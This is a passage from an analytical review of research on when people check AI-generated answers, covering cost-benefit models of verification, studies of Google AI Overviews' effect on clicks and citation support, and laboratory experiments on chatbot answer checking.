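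The same method changes the result of the $20 example. If a check catches 80% of errors in two minutes, κ is about 1.24 minutes, and $20 is equivalent to an hour of the user's time. If repairs cost nothing, the user should check each answer from the 5% system for about 66 seconds and each answer from the 3% system for about 28 seconds. In both cases, 2.1% of the final answers are wrong, so the increase in errors disappears.

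Which version is more accurate probably depends on the task. Someone proofreading a long draft can stop at any point and keep the benefit of the work so far, but someone looking up a date gets no benefit until they find it. The fixed check is therefore the better model for many factual questions.

When Lijo tried other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the share of errors that got through was no longer exactly constant. Whatever the assumption, workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy spend no more time, and let through at least as many errors, as workers who know the true rate. In the main example, suppose the AI is wrong more than 8.5% of the time and the worker believes errors are ten times rarer than they are. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who believes errors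 are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. People who are unsure how accurate a system is should therefore err on the side of checking too much.

The worker would also have to check many drafts to learn that checking is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, they would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, which compared the nine figures in each brief with company filings. When told the drafting system's true error rate, the reviewer switched from checking nothing to checking everything as the rate rose past roughly the break-even point. It therefore followed the zero-one rule, which animals don't. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs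 instead of none. But Lijo had put the costs of checking and of errors in the reviewer's prompt, so this is poor evidence about people, who seldom know either.

Researchers have applied similar reasoning to AI agents. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) treats a more thorough check of an agent's input as worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the loss it avoids. Such a check catches only errors from earlier steps, not the agent's own. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) addresses when a person should step in during an agent's task, with time as the only cost.

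### Workers and their employers

People at work can often also do the task themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who either does a task by hand or delegates it to AI and then decides how much effort to put into verifying the result. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may not succeed.

In the simple rule, catching an error saves the whole loss L, but in this model it only gives the worker a chance to do the task again, at a cost. People who are slow or unreliable at a task therefore have less reason to look for the AI's mistakes, because they are less able to fix them.

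Huang and colleagues show that the worker's best choice is always to work by hand, delegate without verifying, or delegate and verify. A small difference in skill can move a worker from one of these to another, so two workers who are almost equally good at spotting errors may work in completely different ways.

The worker's best choice may be bad for the employer. In the paper's standard example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so delegating without verifying loses the worker an average of 1.4 units through lower accuracy. If doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort, a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors still comes out 0.6 units ahead by delegating.

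The institution gains 14 units from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. When the worker delegates, the institution loses 2.6 units from lower accuracy and saves 0.6 from reduced effort. It ends up 2 units worse off even though the worker has made no mistake and knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

A better AI system can make this worse. Suppose another worker is poor at spotting errors but needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task. With the 65% system, this worker does the task by hand. If the system's success rate rises to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 units in accuracy by delegating, and so gains 0.3 overall, but the institution loses 1 unit. As in the $20 example, the loss occurs because the person changes their behavior after the AI improves.

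Huang and colleagues derive the three ways of working and the conflict of interest by assuming that workers are rational, that each extra bit of verification effort catches fewer errors than the last, and that the institution has more at stake than the worker. The sudden switch between manual work and delegation is a less robust result, because it becomes gradual when they add a penalty that grows as the worker delegates more.

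Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's values from data on a clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of 38 cases alone and 39.5% with AI, a difference of two cases, and took about a third less time with AI. The researchers present this as an illustration of the model, not a test. In their model, a company can make delegating without verifying less attractive by rewarding workers for verification it can observe.

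### Average accuracy and the answer at hand

Every version of the rule requires a value for p, the chance that a particular answer is wrong. A user may know that a system is right 95% of the time, but not whether it is right about the museum. Gans (2026) examines this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. "Jagged" means that a system can answer one question correctly and get a very similar one wrong.

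Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 meters, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 meters. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average span at a random point on the bridge is 6.8 meters. In the same way, users run into gaps in the AI's knowledge more often than you would expect from counting the gaps, because large gaps cover more questions.

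In the full model, questions are points along a line. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Gans shows that the average question falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. Adding known points shrinks the gaps but leaves this ratio unchanged, so a better system still has weak spots that are large compared with its typical gap.

The exact ratio depends on the assumption that the points are scattered at random. The broader argument, that users meet large gaps more often than small ones, requires only that the gaps differ in size. The argument matters less for accuracy tests that use a fair sample of the questions people ask, because such a sample already gives the large gaps their proper weight.

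In Gans's model, users decide whether to rely on the AI, not whether to check it, and a single number combines the difficulty of checking with the stakes. The argument still applies to checking. Suppose that the 3% system in the $20 example gets 1% of one half of its answers wrong and 5% of the other half. A user who can't tell the halves apart checks nothing and loses $60 to three errors per 100 answers. If the user can identify the riskier half and checks only that, checking costs $33 and leaves one $20 error, for a total of $53.

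Knowing where errors are likely therefore removes two-thirds of them and saves $7. A warning that reliably marked the riskier answers would be worth that much to this user. People can also learn from experience where a system is reliable, but Gans shows that they learn slowly when the questions are varied and accuracy changes sharply from one question to the next.

### Answers people ignore

A person who doubts an answer can also ignore it. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models readers who can ignore a research paper, verify it or trust it without checking. Each reader knows the author's reputation, meaning the chance that the paper is right. A reader gains V from using a correct result and loses D from using a wrong one.

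Readers should ignore papers whose chance of being right is below c/V, trust those whose chance is at least 1 − c/D, and verify those in between, where c is the cost of a check, V is the value of a correct paper, and D is the loss from relying on a wrong one. With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, they verify papers with a 20% to 90% chance of being right. If c rises to 0.5, the range narrows to between 50% and 75%, and if c is above about 0.67, they verify nothing. Kuhle also considers checks that miss some errors. Readers should then verify a paper rather than trust it if d·p·L > c, where d is the chance that the check catches an error, p is the chance that the paper is wrong, and L is the loss from relying on it if it is.

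Kuhle's main result is that AI raises the cost of checking, c, by making papers easier to write. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, so each hour of it becomes more valuable as papers multiply. Readers then ignore more unknown authors and trust more established ones without checking. If writing took no effort, the share of papers that anyone verified would fall toward zero.

This is consistent with the diet model, in which the number of poor items makes no difference but a greater supply of good items pushes out the marginal ones. In Kuhle's model, papers of every quality multiply, including those most worth checking.

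These results follow from the assumptions that attention is fixed and that AI speeds up checking less than writing. If AI reduced the attention needed to check a paper by a greater proportion than the effort needed to write one, readers would verify a wider range of papers. Kuhle does not measure which reduction is proportionally larger.

For AI answers, Kuhle's model implies that checking should be most common for systems that people regard as fairly reliable but not reliable enough to trust. People who think a chatbot is usually wrong about the law have no reason to check its legal answers, because they can ignore them. On this point the model corrects the simple rule d·p·L > c, which implies that users should check a system more as its error rate rises.

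Another of Kuhle's results is relevant to d. Suppose carefully written papers are right 80% of the time. If more than 37.5% of all papers on a question repeat the same AI system's answer, a summary of the majority view will repeat that system's errors, and a person who checks an AI answer against it would have almost no chance of catching them.

### Limited effort and other people's habits

Under the simple rule, each check is a separate decision, but someone who has just checked five answers may be too tired to check a sixth. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates people with a limited budget of effort, which falls with each check and recovers between sessions. The simulated users also have a level of trust in each kind of source, and they care more about errors in medicine and finance than in casual questions. If they want to check an answer but don't have enough effort left, they accept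 it.

Zerhoudi ran 200 of these simulated users through 50 sessions each, using real answers written by people and by ChatGPT. When their effort was limited, they verified 34.5% of the answers, compared with 70.2% when it was unlimited. For medical and financial questions, the table shows how often they made a choice they would regret.

| Simulated users | Answers verified | Regret rate, medicine and finance |
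|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0% | 17.1% |
| Limited effort | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited effort | 70.2% | 5.1% |

Users with limited effort did about half as much checking as those with unlimited effort and got about 41% of the reduction in regret. Zerhoudi puts this share at 94%, but that doesn't match the reported rates. Removing the trust component raised the share of answers verified and the regret only slightly, to 35.8% and 13.3%.

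The simulation can't show that people behave like this, because Zerhoudi took the stakes and error rates from earlier research and wrote the effort budget and the decision rule into the program. Given those inputs, it was predictable that the simulated users would check medical answers more than casual ones. The simulation is useful mainly because it adds the order in which answers arrive to the theory. Under the diet model, a person treats two identical answers alike, but a person with an effort budget might check the one that comes early in a session and accept the later one unchecked.

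A person with limited effort can skim many answers and carefully check only those that look doubtful. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) models this combination of low-effort screening and scarce verification. Skimming helps only to the extent that wrong answers look different from right ones.

People may also copy those around them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose to solve a task alone, accept an AI answer, or verify it. They learn whether the AI was right only if they verify its answer, and otherwise tend to form too favorable an impression of it. This resembles the argument that unchecked errors raise people's trust, but Biswas assumes this effect rather than finding it.

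When the simulated people shared only their experiences with the AI, they came to agree without relying on it more overall. Biswas also derives this result mathematically for a simpler version of the model. But when seeing others accept answers unchecked made the simulated people more willing to do the same, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.51. Making other people's checks visible reversed the effect, which was to be expected because the influence of visible checking in that simulation was more than three times as strong as that of unchecked use.

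### Predictions

The foraging and expected-loss models lead to six predictions that researchers can test on people:

1. People check more when a check takes less time or effort. The increase is largest for answers close to the break-even point, and people still ignore the chance to check answers that hardly matter to them.
2. People check more when an error would cost them more. If the error would cost only someone else more, their checking changes little unless they expect to be held responsible.
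3. People check more when they believe a system is wrong more often, until they trust it so little that they ignore its answers. A change in its accuracy that they don't notice has no effect on their checking.
4. People check less when an answer looks complete than when it has an obvious gap, even if both answers are equally likely to be wrong. A complete answer leaves them with little reason to visit another source.
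5. People check less when they have other valuable tasks waiting or when the next AI answer arrives faster. If they have a limited budget of effort, they also check less toward the end of a session.
6. If people judge each answer separately, the same person checks some answers and not others, and checks wrong answers more often than right ones when the wrong ones look different. If people rely on a general level of trust, some check more than others, but each person checks right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

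## What people do with AI summaries in real searches

Google's AI Overviews let researchers see how people treat AI answers when nobody has asked them to evaluate those answers. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, hid the Overviews from some people at random to measure the effect of the Overviews on behavior.

The researchers recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used a desktop computer, with Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google's pages unchanged for 396 people. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style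 version of search. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. The April 2026 draft gives these results for the first two groups:

| | Usual pages | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, Overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click, Overview triggered | 72% | 54% |
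| Clicks per search, no Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no click, no Overview triggered | 50% | 47% |

When a search triggered no Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups behaved almost the same way. The difference in the top two rows therefore comes from the Overviews. They cut clicks to other websites by 38% and made zero-click searches, in which the user opens none of the links, 33% more likely. Agarwal and Sen revised these figures to 39.8% and 34.5% in June. Sen told the podcaster Eric Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that they swapped the groups after the two weeks and got much the same results.

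An Overview's position seems to matter a great deal. More than 80% of the Overviews were at the very top of the page, and hiding those raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding an Overview lower down made almost no difference (0.68 and 0.69). But Google decides where each Overview goes, so the searches with lower Overviews may have differed in kind. The trade site PPC Land, describing the June revision, reports that the effect was clear only for searches seeking information. For searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, it was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

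### Clicks that were never checks

The experiment's 38% figure measures how often an Overview replaces a visit to a website, not how often people check an Overview. The people whose Overviews were hidden had no AI answer to check. They clicked more because they had to build an answer from web pages, and an Overview made much of that work unnecessary.

The lost visits still matter for accuracy, because people who build an answer from several pages check some of it along the way.

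People still made about 0.38 clicks per search when an Overview appeared, and any checks of the Overview are among those clicks. Agarwal and Sen report that only about 8% of all clicks went to pages that an Overview cited. If that means 8% of clicks in searches with an Overview, about three such searches in 100 led to a cited page. The other clicks went to ordinary results, for many reasons, such as wanting more detail or finding that the Overview hadn't answered the question.

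Agarwal and Sen also found that people without Overviews were no more likely than people with them to press the back button after a click or to leave within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the pages they opened. This doesn't fit a claim by Google's head of search, Liz Reid. According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves. If so, hiding the Overviews should have brought those clicks back.

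"Click quality" is an awkward measure for research on checking, because a person who opens a page, confirms a date and leaves after eight seconds has checked successfully but counts as a bounce. The finding about time is more useful. According to the patch model, people should leave each page sooner when their surroundings become richer, as when a search page has a ready-made answer at the top. Agarwal and Sen found no such change. This counts slightly against the model, though the people who still clicked despite an Overview may have had harder questions, which would have kept them on the page longer.

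Satisfaction didn't change either. In a survey at the end, both groups rated their overall satisfaction with Google and the quality of its information at about 4 out of 5, and they rated information as equally easy to find. Agarwal told Seufert that people may have forgotten small gains in convenience by then. Even so, people without Overviews made about 60% more clicks on the affected searches and didn't rate searching as any harder. Opening a page may therefore take less effort, at least on a desktop computer, than the small number of clicks suggests. The ratings don't measure accuracy, since people can't be dissatisfied with errors they don't notice.

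### Who clicks less

Before the experiment, people rated their trust in AI-generated information and their comfort with AI tools. Those who trusted AI information or were comfortable with AI clicked less than others mainly when they could see an AI Overview. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who were comfortable with AI made 0.14 fewer clicks than the others if they could see it, but only 0.01 fewer if the extension had hidden it. For those who trusted AI information, the differences were 0.10 and 0.02.

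The pattern for comfort is statistically significant, but the one for trust could be due to chance. Hiding Overviews also had a larger effect on people over 37 than on younger people, which is hard to explain by familiarity with the technology.

The results for AI Mode are exploratory because so many people avoided it, either by uninstalling the extension or by installing another to get around it. Those who kept using it made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the group with Google's usual pages, and their satisfaction was more than a point lower. But they had chosen to stay, so the random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so satisfaction among everyone assigned to it may have been even lower. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole conversation as one search, so someone who asked four questions and opened one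 link had a click rate of 1 rather than 0.25.

### The Pew study and Google's objections

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the same browsing records in which Chapekis and colleagues found that people rarely opened cited pages. The records cover 68,879 different Google searches from March 2025, of which 18% produced an Overview. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an Overview and 16% of those without.

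These percentages are much lower than those in the experiment, partly because Pew's researchers looked only at the next page a person visited, while the extension recorded every click on the results page.

Pew's researchers didn't control who saw an Overview. They also didn't see the original results pages from March, so they repeated the searches in April to find out which ones produced an Overview. Some people may have seen a different page the first time. The searches with and without Overviews also differed, because questions and longer searches produce Overviews more often. If people with simple questions would have clicked less anyway, Pew's comparison would exaggerate how much Overviews reduce clicks.

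The field experiment suggests that this last problem is small. With Overviews hidden, people clicked nearly as often on searches that would have triggered one (0.61 clicks per search) as on the rest (0.66). If Agarwal and Sen had compared searches with and without an Overview, as Pew did, within the group that saw Google's usual pages, they would have found a 40% difference, very close to the 38% they found by randomizing.

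In their later analysis, Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, and the difference remained. Their estimates also vary a lot from person to person. For a typical person making a short search that isn't phrased as a question, the estimated chance of clicking on a result is about 6% without an Overview and 3% with one. For someone one standard deviation more inclined to click, the chances are about 25% and 14%, so that person is still more likely to click with an Overview than a typical person is without one.

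A Google spokesperson told MediaPost that the Pew study used a flawed methodology and a skewed, unrepresentative set of searches. Search Engine Journal also reported doubts about the sample size and statistical reliability. A sample of 900 people is small for estimating what happens across all of Google, and the summaries may have changed before April. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but the experiment found an effect in the same direction with a method that avoids the main weaknesses.

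In Google's own account, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from year to year, but gave no numbers. This could be true even if each Overview reduces clicks, as long as people search more. In the two-week experiment, people with Overviews made about 98 searches and people without them about 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first group made about 51 clicks in total and the second about 60. Two weeks is too short to rule out a slower change in how often people search.

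Reid also pointed out that someone who asks when the next full moon is may need only the answer. This is a fair objection to treating every missing click as a failure, whether or not Google's traffic figures are accurate.

### Later studies of traffic

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French, before and after Google introduced Overviews across the United States in May 2024. In the October 2026 version, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. An earlier estimate, cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, was about 15%.

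A fall of 5% is compatible with the experiment. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and some of that comes from other search engines. Even if every Google search there had shown an Overview, a 38% cut in clicks would have reduced Wikipedia's search traffic by only about 14%. A 5% fall would require Overviews on somewhat more than a third of the relevant searches, which seems plausible for the factual questions that lead people to an encyclopedia.

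UCLA Anderson Review reports an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that as much as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website. Much of this has nothing to do with AI, since about half of the searches that triggered no Overview in the field experiment also ended without a click.

### What a check of the sources would find

If people did open the cited pages, they would usually find support for what they had read. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* collected 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and ran them on Google. The searches returned 7,583 Overviews, which a language model split into separate claims and compared with the cited pages. The table shows the results for 98,020 claims.

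| What the cited pages contain | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Support in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
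| Conflicting information | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |

The researchers count the claims in the last three rows, together 11.0% of all claims, as unsupported. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their disagreements, accepted 98.

An unsupported claim may still be true. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets even though none of the cited pages mentions it. The researchers also didn't collect the text of pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which may have contained some of the missing support. If those pages supported every claim they possibly could, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were another problem because a page could change after Google wrote the Overview and before the researchers saved the page.

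A supported claim can also be false if its source is wrong. The museum answer would probably count as conflicting information, because Wikipedia had both years. If Wikipedia had given only 1987, the same wrong answer would have counted as clearly supported.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, measured support and accuracy separately. They put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and 96.4% of them produced an Overview. After correcting for their automated checker's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. They also had a language model grade the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate. This comparison covers whole Overviews, so an individual unsupported statement might still be more likely to be wrong.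 But it suggests that checking whether the citations support a health answer is a poor way to judge its accuracy.

The larger audit found support for 94.8% of health claims. The two studies disagree sharply, but they used different questions and methods. The audit had only 74 health Overviews, all from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used realistic questions for a health chatbot, with a median length of 31 words. The audit also counted support from any page the Overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked the pages cited for the particular statement, which is where a reader would look first. Their checker was also strict, and even the corrected figure depends on a sample of 100 statements.

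Health Overviews had no citations in 17.6% of answers to high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, but in only 6.4% of answers to low-risk ones. Readers have to start a new search to check an answer without citations, so checking tended to take more work for the questions where a mistake could do more harm.

### Why the share of searches with an Overview varies

Overviews appeared on 13.7% of the searches in the larger audit, about 42% of those in the field experiment and 96.4% of Agnoli and colleagues' health questions. Most of this spread probably comes from the choice of searches. The audit used searches from Google's trending lists. About half were about sports, and Overviews appeared on only 9.8% of those. Two-word searches made up 41% of the total, and only 3.4% of them produced an Overview. The experiment recorded people's own searches, most of which were for information.

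In the audit, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of the rest, but only about 8% of the searches were questions. Wording can't account for the whole gap, because at those rates questions would have to make up 59% of searches to bring the overall figure to 42%. Longer searches and different topics probably explain much of the remainder. Google also says it holds Overviews back on rapidly changing subjects, which are common among trending searches.

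For the same reason, the 11.0% measures the share of unsupported claims in answers to searches that were popular over 40 days in spring 2026, not the error rate an ordinary user faces.

### What the logs leave out

Search logs record clicks but not the reasons for them. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in predicting whether people are satisfied with AI summaries. In ordinary search, researchers treat a page visit of more than 30 seconds as a good sign. After an AI summary, such a visit may mean that the summary left something out, or that it made the person curious about a related subject. Wang and colleagues try to tell these apart by giving a language model the search, the summary and the text of the pages the person saw. They also collected users' ratings of the summaries to test the predictions against.

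Nobody has comparable ratings for checking, and click data don't record some checks, such as a glance at the results under the Overview or a question to a chatbot on a phone. Agarwal and Sen's preregistration (2026, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*) lists scrolling and time spent on the search page among the main outcomes, but the April draft reports neither. If people with an Overview scrolled down and paused over the other results, some of them may have been checking without clicking.

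In the logs, 72% of searches with an Overview ended without a click, so people checked the answer by opening a link from the results page in at most roughly 28% of them. The true figure must be lower, because many of those clicks had other purposes.

People also saw too many claims to have checked more than a small part of them against a source. The average person with Google's usual pages saw about 42 Overviews in two weeks. If those were like the ones in the audit, they contained about 540 claims, and the cited pages contradicted about 14 of them. The same person made 16 clicks from those search pages, for any purpose. People read an Overview for one or two facts, so they didn't need to check all 540 claims.

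That may have been sensible. Suppose that 9% of answers are wrong, as in Oumi's test, and that opening a page takes a minute and catches 80% of errors. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $4.60. Few people would lose that much by getting a museum's opening year or the date of the next full moon wrong. The logs don't record what a mistake would have cost, so they can't show whether people checked too little.

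### How the predictions fare

The fourth prediction, that people check less when an answer looks complete, has the most support. An Overview at the top of the page gave people less reason to visit another source, and they made far fewer visits. But Agarwal and Sen only compared having an Overview with not having one. A full test would compare a complete answer with one that has an obvious gap, and would count how often people checked the answer instead of how often they clicked.

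The results for trust and comfort fit the third prediction, that people check less when they believe a system is more accurate. They are weak evidence, because the researchers didn't change anyone's beliefs and the result for trust is uncertain. An Overview at the top pushes the other results down, so the effect of position fits the first prediction, that people check more when checking takes less effort. The effect fits equally well with the simpler idea that people read whatever comes first.

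These studies don't test the second prediction, about the consequences of errors, because searches for information can be trivial or serious. They don't test the fifth either, since nobody varied how many other tasks people had waiting or how quickly the answers arrived.

The large differences between people in the Pew data fit the sixth prediction, since we would expect them if each person relies on a general level of trust. They could also reflect differences in what people search for or in how habitually they click. Under the same prediction, people who rely on general trust should check right and wrong answers at about the same rate. Testing that requires experiments in which the researchers know which answers are wrong.

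## Do people check when they can? Laboratory experiments

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people recruited through Prolific six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For each participant, the researchers planted wrong answers to three randomly chosen questions and showed correct answers to the other three. The final sample was 199 people aged 19 to 78, about half of whom used chatbots every day.

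The questions were obscure, and each had a tempting wrong answer. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study and Asian elephants in a 2006 study, but the elephants became more famous, and several websites wrongly put them first. The chatbot's wrong answer was the elephants. Another asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito.

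The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave links to its sources. People could ask it follow-up questions, open its links, or click a "Web Search" button that showed Google's results for the question, without an AI Overview. They could also visit any other site, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they visited. Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment on chatbots that express uncertainty had instead relied on people's own reports of using other sources.

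### Two kinds of people

Yazan and colleagues separated AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI summaries, from ordinary web pages. Across all the questions, people opened an ordinary page 55% of the time. If everyone had had a 55% chance of checking each answer, independent of their other choices, almost everyone would have checked some answers and skipped others. The table compares that expected pattern with what people did.

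| Questions for which a person opened an ordinary page | People | Expected if everyone checked at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 82 | 6 |
| One to five | 54 | 191 |
| None | 63 | 2 |

Some of the 63 checked in other ways, by visiting AI sources or questioning the chatbot further. Only 13% of participants did none of these things on any question. But the researchers had removed people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, so the share who never checked was probably higher among everyone who started.

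The 82 may not have been very thorough either. Google's results page counted as an ordinary page, so one click on the search button was enough to be counted among them. The median number of ordinary pages per question was one.

Very few people used the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary pages they opened. This is odd in foraging terms, because those links were the nearest patch. One reason may be that the search button was almost as close and offered sources the chatbot hadn't picked. A researcher who counted only clicks on cited pages, as field studies of AI Overviews often have to, would have missed nearly all the checking in this experiment.

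Yazan and colleagues then looked for what predicted whether a person would open an ordinary page for a given question. They measured this in odds, the chance of opening one divided by the chance of not opening one. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong changed the odds by about 2%, which is not a detectable difference. Trust in chatbots mattered most. The odds were about 15 times lower for someone one standard deviation more trusting than average. Rating a question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot had a much smaller effect, raising the odds by about 50%.

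People who trusted chatbots more were also less likely to visit any outside source, AI or otherwise, and more likely to check the chatbot's answer by sending it another message.

Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as prior, but they measured it after the six questions. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three errors would reasonably report less trust, so some of the effect may be due to checking lowering trust. The difficulty ratings have the same problem, because people rated each question after answering it and doing any checking. The split between the 82 and the 63 doesn't depend on either rating.

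### Habit or answer-by-answer choice

Most of these participants either checked answers throughout or accepted them throughout, whereas people who weighed each answer would check the doubtful ones and accept the rest. In the fitted model, about 90% of the variation that remains after accounting for trust, difficulty and the other measured factors is between people, and almost none is between questions, so checking looks like a habit.

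This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people had few reasons to treat the six questions differently. Under the rule from the expected-loss models, a check is worthwhile when d·p·L > c. The loss from a mistake, L, was the same small sum each time, and the search button kept the cost of checking, c, about equal. The topics were all unfamiliar, with average familiarity ratings of about 2 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had also edited the wrong answers to match the structure of the right ones, including links. A person who carefully weighed six such similar answers would make the same choice each time, as the diet model predicts.

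For the same reason, the finding that people checked right and wrong answers equally often shows that the wrong ones didn't look wrong, but not that people would ignore a visible sign of error.

The difficulty ratings are harder to explain away. When people thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were in effect raising their estimate of p, the chance of error. That should have strongly affected whether they checked, but the effect was modest, and the timing of the ratings may have inflated it.

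Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 a question. Yazan and colleagues describe the £0.10 in one place as payment for each question answered and in another as a reward for accuracy. Even if it depended on accuracy, half the answers were wrong and a check always corrected them, a check would have earned 5 pence on average, or about 14 seconds' pay at the hourly rate. If money were the only motive, hardly anyone should have checked, so the 82 who did need explaining as much as the 63 who did not. The 82 may have wanted to do the job properly, or taken the search button as a hint about what the researchers expected.

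The best defense of the foraging account is that a habit can be a sensible policy, because deciding whether to check also takes effort. In the earlier example of a system that is wrong 3% of the time, a user who could pick out the riskier half of its answers saved $7 per 100 answers, or 7 cents each. At $20 an hour, 7 cents pays for about 13 seconds of the user's time. If judging which half an answer belongs to takes longer than that, the user does better with a blanket rule. People who settle on a rule that has worked well enough and stop reconsidering it are satisficing in their choice of rule.

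The reply is plausible, but Yazan and colleagues' data can't confirm it. A learned policy should change when conditions do, but these participants had only about 20 minutes and no feedback on which answers were wrong. Participants whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong did not check more overall. They may have checked less, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

A better test would change the stakes partway through, for example by raising the reward on some questions from 10 pence to £5. People who weigh whether to check each answer would start checking the answers to those questions immediately. People with a learned policy would adjust after a while, and people with a fixed disposition would carry on as before.

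The participants' accounts don't settle the question either. Asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 described checking only under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. But only 54 participants opened an ordinary page for some questions and not others. At least 61 of the 115 must therefore have opened one for every question or for none, perhaps because all six questions met their conditions or none did.

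### Chatbots against search engines

Other experiments compared people using a chatbot with people using a search engine. The largest, reported in *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned about 1,500 Americans to use ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or three theme parks by criteria the researchers had set. Participants could also visit other websites. Only 12% of the ChatGPT users did so, compared with 73% of the Google users, according to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*.

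The gap exaggerates the difference in checking, because most Google users had to open pages to get an answer at all. On the theme-park task, where the information was harder to find, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users, and the ChatGPT users were faster. Relying on the chatbot without checking was therefore reasonable. Still, 41% of ChatGPT users chose the wrong park, and if the 12% figure holds for that task, at least 29% did so without opening any other site.

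*How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's Bing Chat, which gives citations, with ordinary Bing on three types of task. People put in less effort with the chatbot, liked it better and found it no less credible. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary of the results, people performed equally well with both but felt more successful with the chatbot. This difference matters because satisficers stop searching when they feel they have succeeded.

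Neither comparison shows what people do when they have both tools. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) put a search engine and a chatbot side by side on one screen. The 22 participants, mostly well educated and in their twenties, each answered four yes-or-no health questions while thinking aloud. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, a much older model, and gave no sources. Participants used both tools in 45 of the 88 tasks, search alone in 26 and the chatbot alone in 17.

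In the 17 chatbot-only tasks, only one participant tried to check the answer, by asking the chatbot which studies supported its claim. That participant reached the right answer. Another said there was no source and no way to tell whether the answer was true, then decided to trust it completely.

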